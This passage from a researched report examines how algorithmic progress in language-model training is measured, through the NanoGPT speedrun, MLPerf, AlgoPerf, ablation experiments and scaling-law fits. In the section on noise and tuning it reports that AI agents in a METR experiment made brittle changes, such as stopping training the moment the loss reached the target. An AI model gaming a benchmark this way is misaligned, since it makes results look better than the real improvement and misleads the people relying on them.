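| 3, October 2024 | A new optimiser, Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 | Fewer tokens |
| 6, October 2024 | Muon's extra work shared among the eight chips | 15.2 to 13.1 | 1.16 | Faster code |
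| 7, October 2024 | A newer version of the PyTorch software | 13.1 to 12.0 | 1.09 | Faster code |
| 10, November 2024 | A 16-bit format for intermediate results | 8.2 to 7.8 | 1.05 | Faster code |
| 17, December 2024 | One attention layer removed, with smaller changes | 3.80 to 3.57 | 1.06 | Mostly fewer operations per token |
| 21, timed again in February 2025 | New timing rules | 2.933 to 2.997 | 0.98 | None; same method |

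The three faster-code records together gave a speed-up of 1.33, none of which would show up in compute calculated as 6 × N × D. Yet over the first 21 records, compute and time fell by almost the same factor. The tokens needed dropped from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while the model stayed about the same size and the time fell by a factor of 15. That leaves a factor of only 1.1 for everything else. Gundlach, using AI tools to work out the FLOP from the logs, estimates the same factor for the whole contest. The residual is probably below 1.33 because some other records made each token slower to process. Muon, for example, does extra calculations at every step but needs fewer steps.

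Improvements to code made a larger difference before the contest began. In an April analysis of the speedrun, METR (2026) cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019. That speedup includes gains from flash attention and shorter number formats. Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 would then come from running the operations faster. METR's July study nevertheless cites the roughly 700-fold figure as a reduction in compute, which at these rates overstates the algorithmic gain more than tenfold.

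### The pace of the records and their cost

A 33-fold speed-up in 23 months is about 6-fold per year, but that rate is weak evidence of how fast the field as a whole is progressing. In April, METR sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where the idea came from. Ideas imported from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7 to the speed-up, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, so most of the early speed-up came from updating an old training recipe.

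Progress since then has been slower and less even. Between record 19, in January 2025, and April 2026, the record time fell by 57%, or about half each year. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months.

METR's July study also estimated the labour behind the records. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, with most of that time going into ideas that failed. For the other records, METR had an AI model estimate the hours from the code changes, then scaled the estimates up because the model had underestimated the hours for the six known records by 37%. The total is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Before record 19, each 1% of speed-up cost about $200. Since then the cost has stayed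 near $2,500, with no clear upward trend.

These figures are very uncertain, as METR stresses. They also leave out the research that contributors borrowed. Changes that contributors invented took roughly 8 times as much work per 1% gained as changes they imported, so the early records seem to have taken little work partly because other people had already developed the ideas.

### MLPerf, AlgoPerf and other contests

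Other contests hold different things fixed. DAWNBench, an early one, measured the dollar cost of training a classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown report that the lowest cost fell by a factor of 184, from $2,323 at the start to $12.60. They also measured the compute needed to reach the same accuracy, and found that it fell by a factor of 10. Most of the difference comes from chips, cloud prices and utilisation.

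MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, fixes the model, the data and the quality to reach. In its main division, entrants choose the chips and how many to use. One task is a short stretch of training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. In November 2025 NVIDIA reported a record of 10 minutes with 5,120 of its Blackwell chips. By June 2026 it had cut the time by 29%, to 7.07 minutes, but it used 8,192 chips, so total chip-minutes rose by 13%. Performance per chip did rise in the November round, by 42% over the round before, which NVIDIA credits to a 4-bit number format and better software. Neither reduces the number of operations, so MLPerf mainly measures hardware and engineering.

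AlgoPerf, also from MLCommons, comes closest to isolating the training algorithm. It fixes the chips, models, data and targets, and entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings. A version of the optimiser Shampoo won the first round in 2024, training about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline. But AlgoPerf excludes new architectures, which Gundlach finds contributed more to the speedrun than any other kind of change.

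A separate track of the speedrun also lets entrants change only the optimiser, and it counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster code does not improve a result. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran AI agents on this track with an initial goal of fewer than 3,500 steps. It later tested 18 AI models, and its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a best result of 2,726 steps across 153 autonomous runs. Q Labs runs a "slowrun" that reverses the speedrun's design by fixing the training data at 100 million tokens and having entrants compete for the lowest loss.

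| Contest | Fixed | Free | Measured | Mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Chips, data, target loss | Architecture, optimiser, code | Time | Algorithms and code |
| Speedrun, optimiser track | Model, data, target loss | Optimiser and its settings | Steps | Data efficiency of the optimiser |
| MLPerf Training | Model, data, target quality | Chips and their number, code | Time | Hardware and engineering |
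| AlgoPerf | Chips, models, data, targets | Optimiser and its settings | Time | The training algorithm |
| Slowrun | Amount of data | Architecture, optimiser, compute | Loss | Data efficiency |

### Noise, tuning and scale

The speedrun's great strength is that anyone can check it. The code and logs are public, and the timed part of a run costs less than a dollar at $3.44 per chip-hour, the price Gundlach cites for 2024.

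Seconds are a less stable unit than operations, however. djdumpling ran nearly the same code on two rented machines, and it took 80.4 seconds on eight H200 chips and 85.9 on eight H100s, against an official time of about 81.8. The 5.5-second gap between the runs was far larger than the 0.6-second improvement at issue. To account for such differences, the contest times each new entry against a fresh run of the previous record on the same machine and subtracts the improvement from the official time. In an example METR gives, the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code 86.22, so the record moved from 86.10 to 85.58. Each official time therefore depends on a long series of subtractions and may differ from the new entry's measured time.

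Entrants also tune to the target. The 81.2-second submission added a small correction to the attention layers, which lowered the loss slightly below 3.28. Its designers then used that margin to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. Cutting those steps without the correction would have saved more time, but the loss would have missed the target by 0.003. AI agents went further in METR's July experiment, which started them from record 78 with budgets of up to $10,000. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found real gains of about 1.5% and 1%. But the contest's maintainer would have rejected some of their changes as too brittle, including one that ended training as soon as the loss reached the target. METR estimated that only 50 to 60% of the speed-up came from changes he would accept.

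Such a short run also works against some good methods. djdumpling tried several newer optimisers that keep a slowly changing average of past adjustments. They failed, probably because the average needs more than 1,500 steps to become useful and the run is shorter than that. A variant that processed shorter stretches of text early on saved time per step, but lost more than that because the software had to recompile whenever the length changed. That delay would be negligible in a run lasting weeks. Gundlach expects start-up and data loading to distort the times more as the record time falls, and recommends counting FLOP instead.

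Any fixed target eventually becomes too easy to be informative. An A100 chip at top speed would need only about 20 seconds to do all the operations required to train EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet's accuracy. OpenAI promised in 2020 to keep publicly tracking the most efficient models, but the latest entry in its table is from May 2019.

The evidence on whether the gains carry over to larger models is mixed. Jordan concedes that some of the methods probably won't carry over. In October 2024, when the speedrun's method was about 3.5 times faster than the original, he scaled it up to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, for $233. Karpathy's reproduction had cost $576, so the gain at this size was 2.5 times. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, credits the speedrun with many of the improvements in his 2026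 replication of GPT-2. According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger language models, also adopted Muon.

Gundlach finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains at the smaller size. Both sizes are far below the scale that regulators care about. A record run from early 2025 used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, about 18 million times less than the EU's threshold. An innovation whose gain grows with compute might never produce a record at that scale.

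## Controlled experiments on individual innovations

Researchers can test directly whether a gain grows with compute. They train two versions of a model that differ in one component, such as the optimiser, and repeat the comparison at several sizes to get a scaling curve for each version. If the curves are parallel on logarithmic axes, the gain is the same at every scale. If they spread apart, it grows with compute, and if they converge, it shrinks. An ablation, which needs less compute, swaps a single part of a modern model for its older equivalent at only one model size.

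*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses both designs. A group at MIT led by Gundlach released it in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho's group got that figure by fitting a statistical model to published results, a method that estimates the total gain but doesn't show which innovations produced it.

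### Swapping the parts of a small transformer

The MIT group ran its ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter using roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The group tried several learning rates for each swap, then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Component | Older and newer version | Gain |
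|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | GeLU, SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding, which tells the model where each token stands | Sinusoidal, rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range | After each block, before it | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm, RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |
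| Optimiser | SGD, AdamW | 1.67 |

These gains are small, and they also overlap. The group reversed four of the changes at once to build a "Retro Transformer", close to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but the fitted scaling curves give a factor of 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts a factor of 21.7, and the measured gain is 7.9. The group's explanation is that the parts of each design work well together, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a new model than in its original design. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a gain of 2.7 over the Retro Transformer, much closer to the prediction.

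Some changes are hard to test in such a small model, so the paper uses other people's results for them. It assumes a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76, and the published 22,000 is 290 times as large.

### Gains that grow with compute

The group then tested whether scale could account for the missing factor. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. To give the LSTM a fair chance, they ran a separate search for its learning rates at 11 sizes. They also removed dropout, a standard technique that turned out to hurt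 it, and used a single layer because two layers did worse at every size.

After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the losses, they fitted these curves to the results above 10¹⁶ FLOP:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gains from the other changes depend much less on scale. The Retro Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and the loss curves for transformers trained with SGD and AdamW are nearly parallel. The paper therefore treats the component changes as having the same gain at every scale. That is a fair description of the range tested, but small differences in exponents add up over many orders of magnitude. Taken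 at face value, exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would double the gain from the post-2017 changes between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, gives most of the missing factor:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's balance of parameters and data | 352 | 72% |
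| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including 2 for mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

For this table, the group adjusted the Retro Transformer's curve using the formula for the gain from rebalancing, and did not train a model with Kaplan's balance. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.5 for the published 22,000-fold gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data, tokenisers, many small innovations the group didn't test, or errors in the extrapolation.

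The extrapolation may well contain errors, because the total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has changed greatly between versions. Epoch AI, working from an earlier version, reports a gain of over 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the figure the paper was meant to explain. The ICML abstract gives 6,930×, and the current text gives 3,360×. The current figure is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead of 10²³, but this explains only about a factor of 2 of its difference from the figure Epoch AI reports.

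If the account is right, developers with different budgets have seen very different rates of progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms is only about 20-fold. Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain over ten years, so a researcher working at that scale would have gained less from algorithms than from chips.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of reference method. *On the Origin* gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which progress relative to the LSTM but not relative to an ordinary transformer. The example assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2-fold gain, which may well be wrong. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The sizes differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If so, the largest models have also progressed relative to ordinary transformers, and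 *On the Origin* understates how much of the progress depends on scale.

### Gains that fade

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already suggested dividing innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They first estimated gains from published results. In English-to-German translation, the smaller of the two original transformers beat the best earlier system using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a compute gain of over 20-fold. A similar comparison for the larger transformer gives about 50-fold. They class the transformer as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts (7- to 11-fold) and sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones (4.8- to 7-fold).

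Some of these estimates compare whole models and attribute the difference to a single innovation. The 11-fold estimate for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million. The two models differ in many other ways, and they were trained on different chips.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments, using GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They calculated each variant's gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps it needed to match the baseline's final loss. If a variant never reached that loss, they used its own best loss as the target instead.

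| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, a memory-saving variant | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Flash attention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

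The compute-dependent changes hurt the small model and were roughly neutral in the larger one, as the framework predicts. But the combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the number of parameters roughly doubled. Sanderson and colleagues count this result as support for their framework because the gains stayed above 1 at both sizes. Two sizes this close together can't establish that a gain holds across scales, and these results suggest that it shrinks as models grow.

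Another reason for caution is that the experiments cover only the early part of training, which takes about 600,000 steps in full for the larger model. The published table is also inconsistent. It gives both attention variants a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1.

Optimisers offer a better test, because researchers can change them without altering the rest of the model. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice, in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. Earlier papers had claimed that many of these optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW.

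Most of the claimed advantage came from badly tuned baselines. Several of those papers used a training recipe based on GPT-3's. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the recipe's learning rate made the AdamW baseline up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. They therefore tuned every optimiser separately, one setting at a time, until no change brought a meaningful improvement. They also compared only finished runs, because the optimisers' ranking can reverse near the end of training as the learning rate falls.

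After this tuning, no optimiser was more than about 1.4 times faster than AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. They were 1.3 to 1.4 times faster in the smallest models but only about 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues measured speed by the number of training tokens, which leaves out the extra operations these optimisers perform at each step. Those operations can increase the computation per step by up to 10%, which could cancel most of the saving at the largest size. At that size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but didn't do better on ten tests, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15.

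These results affect how to interpret the speedrun, since Muon was its most important invention. The advantage of matrix-based optimisers shrank as models grew, but it increased with the amount of data per parameter. Muon may therefore still help in large models, because many developers train on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. At those ratios, however, other matrix-based optimisers, such as Soap, outperformed Muon.

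Estimates for the same innovation can also differ considerably between experiments. For rotary position encoding, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.7 from published models and measured 1.87 and 1.35. *On the Origin* measured 1.44 and cites an earlier range of 1.1 to 1.3. Because most single innovations are worth less than a factor of 2, disagreements of this size make it hard to get a reliable total by combining individual estimates.

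### How much comes from data

None of these experiments changes the training data. Neither does the speedrun, from which Gundlach derived his rate of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size fixed. To estimate what data adds, he used Karpathy's replications of GPT-2, which were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. The replication of the largest GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag after fewer than 30 billion tokens, while OpenAI may have used 100 billion. The replication of the smallest took fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original, a gain of around 10 times. Including a data gain of that size would raise the yearly rate from 1.6 to about 2.2.

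Karpathy also avoided OpenAI's repeated passes through the data and chose a better balance between data and parameters, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Educational text may also help on HellaSwag in particular. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, contributed a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. *On the Origin* points to a large comparison in which a tenfold gain was claimed for one new dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. The gain from data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small training runs but hurt those with enough compute.

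Epoch AI nevertheless thinks data explains much of the progress in finished models. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If the compute needed had fallen tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but Epoch AI argues that the two architectures aren't different enough to make that plausible. Scale-dependent innovations could explain part of that gain, but they can't easily explain why capabilities kept rising in the year before February 2026, when training compute grew little. Better data could, although Epoch AI isn't sure that either explanation works quantitatively.

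Gundlach's two lines of evidence give different gains for 2019 to 2023. The experiments behind *On the Origin* predicted 2.85, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77. He suspects that some speedrun tricks don't carry over to larger models and that the experiments missed some innovations.

### Byrnes's accounting

The researcher Steven Byrnes draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same experiments. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he sorts the changes since 2018 into categories and asks how much each could have contributed to an exponential trend.

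He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5 for the other changes in *On the Origin*, and 2 for tricks the paper left out. He puts methods that let models handle long texts in a separate category, which he considers important but doesn't know how to quantify. Engineering for particular chips can make training much more efficient than a careless first version, but the gains are limited because a chip can't exceed its top speed. Better data, including text written by experts or generated by stronger models, clearly helps, though he can't say by how much. Some changes, such as handling images, add abilities and can't be measured as efficiency gains.

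As a check, he divides up the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. Cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, the learning algorithm for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. This shows that his account is possible, but it is weak evidence for it, because he chose the factors knowing the total and other combinations would fit equally well.

Byrnes originally allowed only a factor of 3 to 5 for the learning algorithm, but raised it after readers objected. One reader listed techniques in recent Chinese models that *On the Origin* hadn't tested, including new ways to route tokens between experts and to compress the memory used by attention. The reader credited Muon alone with a factor of about 2, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Wen and colleagues. A member of the MIT group replied that such techniques matter but are outside the scope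 of the paper, which covers 2012 to early 2023.

The same reader disputed Byrnes's estimate of up to 20 for engineering, pointing out that large training runs had used 30% to 55% of their chips' top speed since 2019, with no strong upward trend. Byrnes accepted the data but argued that engineers have had to work hard just to keep utilisation steady as clusters grew.

The reader also objected that Gopher reached the same HellaSwag scores as two families of models from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of unpublished algorithms at DeepMind. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times more text from books, so data could explain the result equally well. Since the models differed in both algorithms and data, the comparison can't show which explains the result.

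The speedrun is harder for Byrnes to explain, because token use fell 13.7-fold over its first 21 records and he allows at most a 10-fold gain from the learning algorithm since 2018. He could answer that entrants tuned heavily for one small model, and that the gain was smaller when Jordan scaled the method up. Even so, his limit looks too low for small models. The experiments so far don't reach the scale of frontier models.

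### What extrapolation to 10²⁵ FLOP requires

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments of *On the Origin* took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the 6 × N × D rule. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 50 million times higher. Predicting a gain at that scale from runs this small requires several assumptions, and the paper's sensitivity tests show how much the prediction depends on them.

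The extrapolation assumes, among other things, that the LSTM and transformer curves both stay straight on logarithmic axes. Even if they do, a small error in the slope matters. The group varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain at 2023 compute then ranged from 485 to 35,860, a 74-fold spread. Extending the same calculation to 10²⁵ FLOP widens the spread to roughly 500-fold.

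The margins of error on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they cover only the fit to these runs. Hoffmann and colleagues, using different data and a different way of splitting text, found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers. That is 0.061 higher than the MIT group's 0.093, a gap more than twice the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents. Changing the data can therefore alter the exponent more than changing the architecture does. The extrapolation holds only if frontier data affects both architectures in the same proportion. The table of gains at 2023 compute also combines the two sources, taking the LSTM's disadvantage from the MIT group's curves and the rebalancing gain from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

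The older method must also be as well tuned as the newer one at every size. The group acknowledges that a thorough search might find settings that let LSTMs scale better. Researchers needed several years to find the right balance of parameters and data for transformers, and hardly anyone has done similar work on LSTMs. No developer has a reason to train an LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP, so nobody is likely to check its curve at that scale.

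Small-scale studies can lead researchers to miss some innovations and overrate others, such as Muon. Sparse attention looked harmful at 50 million parameters but neutral at 110 million, so a laboratory that tested only the smaller model would have dropped it.

Wen and colleagues extrapolated from runs of up to about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times more than the runs in *On the Origin*. From 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of data. Yet the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 had already chosen a variant of Muon. Their choice doesn't refute the prediction, because they may have had other reasons and they trained with a different balance of data and parameters. But it shows that even a careful study at 10²¹ FLOP leaves doubt about whether an innovation helps or hurts at the frontier.

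The innovations' shares of the gains are more stable than the total gain. In all of the group's sensitivity tests, the move to transformers and the rebalancing of data and parameters accounted for most of the progress they could measure. Both changes were complete by 2022, so they provide little evidence of how fast developers have improved their methods since then.

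## Statistical estimates from published training results

Experiments at the scale of frontier models cost too much for most researchers, so statistical estimates use results that developers have published from hundreds of past training runs. Researchers collect each model's performance, size, training data and date, then fit a scaling law with an added term that improves over time. If later models outperform earlier ones that had the same resources, researchers attribute the difference to algorithmic progress. But nobody chose these models to make a fair comparison, and methods improved while models and datasets were growing, which makes the effects hard to separate.

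### The first fit, on image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu introduced this approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) because they distrusted estimates based on a fixed accuracy target. In their data, the compute needed to identify 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to identify 88% halved every 0.7 months. A statistical fit uses models at every level of accuracy to estimate a single rate.

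They extended an earlier dataset of 124 image classifiers and modelled accuracy P as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data:

$$P = \sigma(\alpha_1 + \alpha_y t + \alpha_c \ln C)\times\sigma(\beta_1 + \beta_y t + \beta_d \ln D)$$

Here C is training compute, D is the number of training images and t is the number of years since 2012. The constant α_y measures how much a year of better methods helps, and α_c measures how much extra compute helps. Their fitted values are 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of progress is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of the dataset (bootstrapping). The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 per year, with a range from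 1.4 to 10.

Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu think AlexNet's accuracy was too easy a target to show the full gain. They also suggest that retrained old models benefit from modern software libraries, which would hide some progress. The software explanation is doubtful because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, which a faster library doesn't change. Better software may instead have made progress look faster in Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate. They calculated some models' compute from chip time, often assuming 30% utilisation, so a rise in utilisation would look like an algorithmic gain.

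Erdil and Besiroglu also used the fitted formula to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to an improvement. Changing the date, compute and dataset in the formula one at a time shows how much accuracy each change adds, but the amounts depend on the order of the changes. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to average each contribution over all six possible orders. By this measure, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and compute for 35%. Between two later classifiers, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, algorithms account for 25%, compute for 50% and data for 25%.

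### Collecting a decade of language models

Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2024. They searched the literature for models with a reported perplexity on the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103 benchmarks. The two WikiText benchmarks are collections of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

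The search covered 226 papers and about 410 models, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves. Only 231 models had all the figures needed for the fit. To stop a few papers from dominating, the researchers kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more. They also left out distilled models and models that look up text while answering, because these follow different scaling laws.

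The remaining models date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. About 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a thousand times the top of this range.

### A scaling law that improves with time

Ho and colleagues put effective parameters and effective data into the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, so each of its two penalties shrinks every year:

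$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y t}$$

The exponents α and β describe how much a larger model or dataset helps, while α_y and β_y describe how much a year of better methods helps. The growth rates of effective parameters and effective data are therefore α_y/α and β_y/β. The formula doesn't include a minimum loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate one.

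The first version of the paper gives 0.068 for α, 0.004 for α_y, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β_y. Take a model trained on 10 billion tokens. A year of better methods multiplies its data penalty by e^(−0.036), a reduction of 3.5%. To get the same reduction with the old methods, a developer would need e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46, times as much data, which is 24.6 billion tokens. The parameter penalty falls by only 0.4%, equivalent to 1.06 times as many parameters. The gain in compute is the product of the two:

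$$2.46 \times 1.06 \approx 2.6 \text{ times a year}, \qquad T_{1/2} = \frac{12 \ln 2}{0.900 + 0.059} \approx 8.7 \text{ months}$$

The published estimate is 8.4 months. It differs slightly because it is the median over resampled datasets, and because the constants above are rounded.

The result is also fragile because the rate comes from dividing one very small number by another. Lowering β from 0.040 to 0.030 would raise the gain in data efficiency from 2.5 to 3.3 times a year. A similar change occurred when Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected some errors for the final version, presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Their estimate of β fell to 0.030, and the median halving time fell from 8.4 months to 6.1.

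### Choosing a formula, and the figure of eight months

The formula above is one of 15 that Ho and colleagues considered. The others differ in whether progress affects parameters, data or both, in which constants vary by benchmark, and in whether the exponents can change. To choose among them, they removed one model from the dataset, fitted each formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. They preferred a version in which A and B vary by benchmark but the exponents and rates of progress don't. It explained about 91% of the variation in the results left out of the fit.

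Most of that success comes from model size and data. According to the error table in the final version, a formula that assumes no progress over time has an average squared error of 0.063, compared with 0.047 for the preferred formula. This implies that the formula without progress would still explain roughly 88% of the variation. The evidence for the rate of progress is therefore a fairly small improvement in fit.

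The estimate holds up reasonably well when the analysis changes in minor ways. The final version reports these halving times, all with 90% intervals:

| Analysis | Median, months | Interval, months | Median as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 | 3.9 |
| With a floor on the loss | 5.4 | 2.4–10.8 | 4.7 |
| Allowing for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6–11.8 | 4.5 |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's own training text | 5.7 | 1.7–12.6 | 4.3 |
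| Allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 4.5 | 1.5–9.9 | 6.3 |
| Different formulas combined | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 3.0 |

The widely quoted halving time of about 8 months for the compute needed comes from combining the formulas. Its interval of roughly 2 to 22 months corresponds to efficiency gains of anywhere from 1.5 to more than 100 times a year. Ho and colleagues, who made the estimate, are sceptical of the fast end. All these figures are for reaching a fixed loss on Wikipedia or Penn Treebank text. They include gains from better data but not from post-training.

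The researchers also compared later models with earlier ones of similar perplexity. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. Both halving times are above the preferred formula's 90% interval. But each estimate is based on only a few models, and the equivalent estimates in the first version ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 months.

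### The transformer and the share due to compute

To estimate the value of the transformer, Ho and colleagues added a constant that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The dataset contained 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly LSTMs and similar networks. They estimated the constant at 5.4%, then calculated how far they could cut N and D before losing that advantage. This gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. They equate this gain to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

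At 10²² FLOP the gain is 8.4, almost the same, because the formula gives transformers and LSTMs the same exponents and so can't represent an advantage that grows steadily with scale. The ablation study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* let the exponents differ and estimated the gain from LSTMs to early transformers at 352 for a similar amount of compute.

The 22,000-fold gain that *On the Origin* tried to explain comes from assuming that the compute needed halved every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023. Using the preferred formula's 6.1 months instead would give a gain of over 200,000-fold. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They call the extrapolation naive, partly because some gains depend on scale.

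Over the same nine years, they estimate, physical training compute grew about a million times. Multiplied together, the two factors give a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute, of which physical compute contributed 58% on a logarithmic scale. Shapley values give compute a larger share:

| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
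| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Ho and colleagues conclude that 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance came from scaling up compute, and 5% to 40% from algorithms. The share from algorithms is smaller when the comparison starts later. They attribute this mainly to faster growth in compute, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

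### Why the fit struggles to separate methods from compute

Newer models tend to be bigger as well as better designed. If every 2020 model had been ten times larger than every 2018 model, no statistical method could determine how much of the improvement came from size. Real datasets contain enough exceptions to allow an estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on them.

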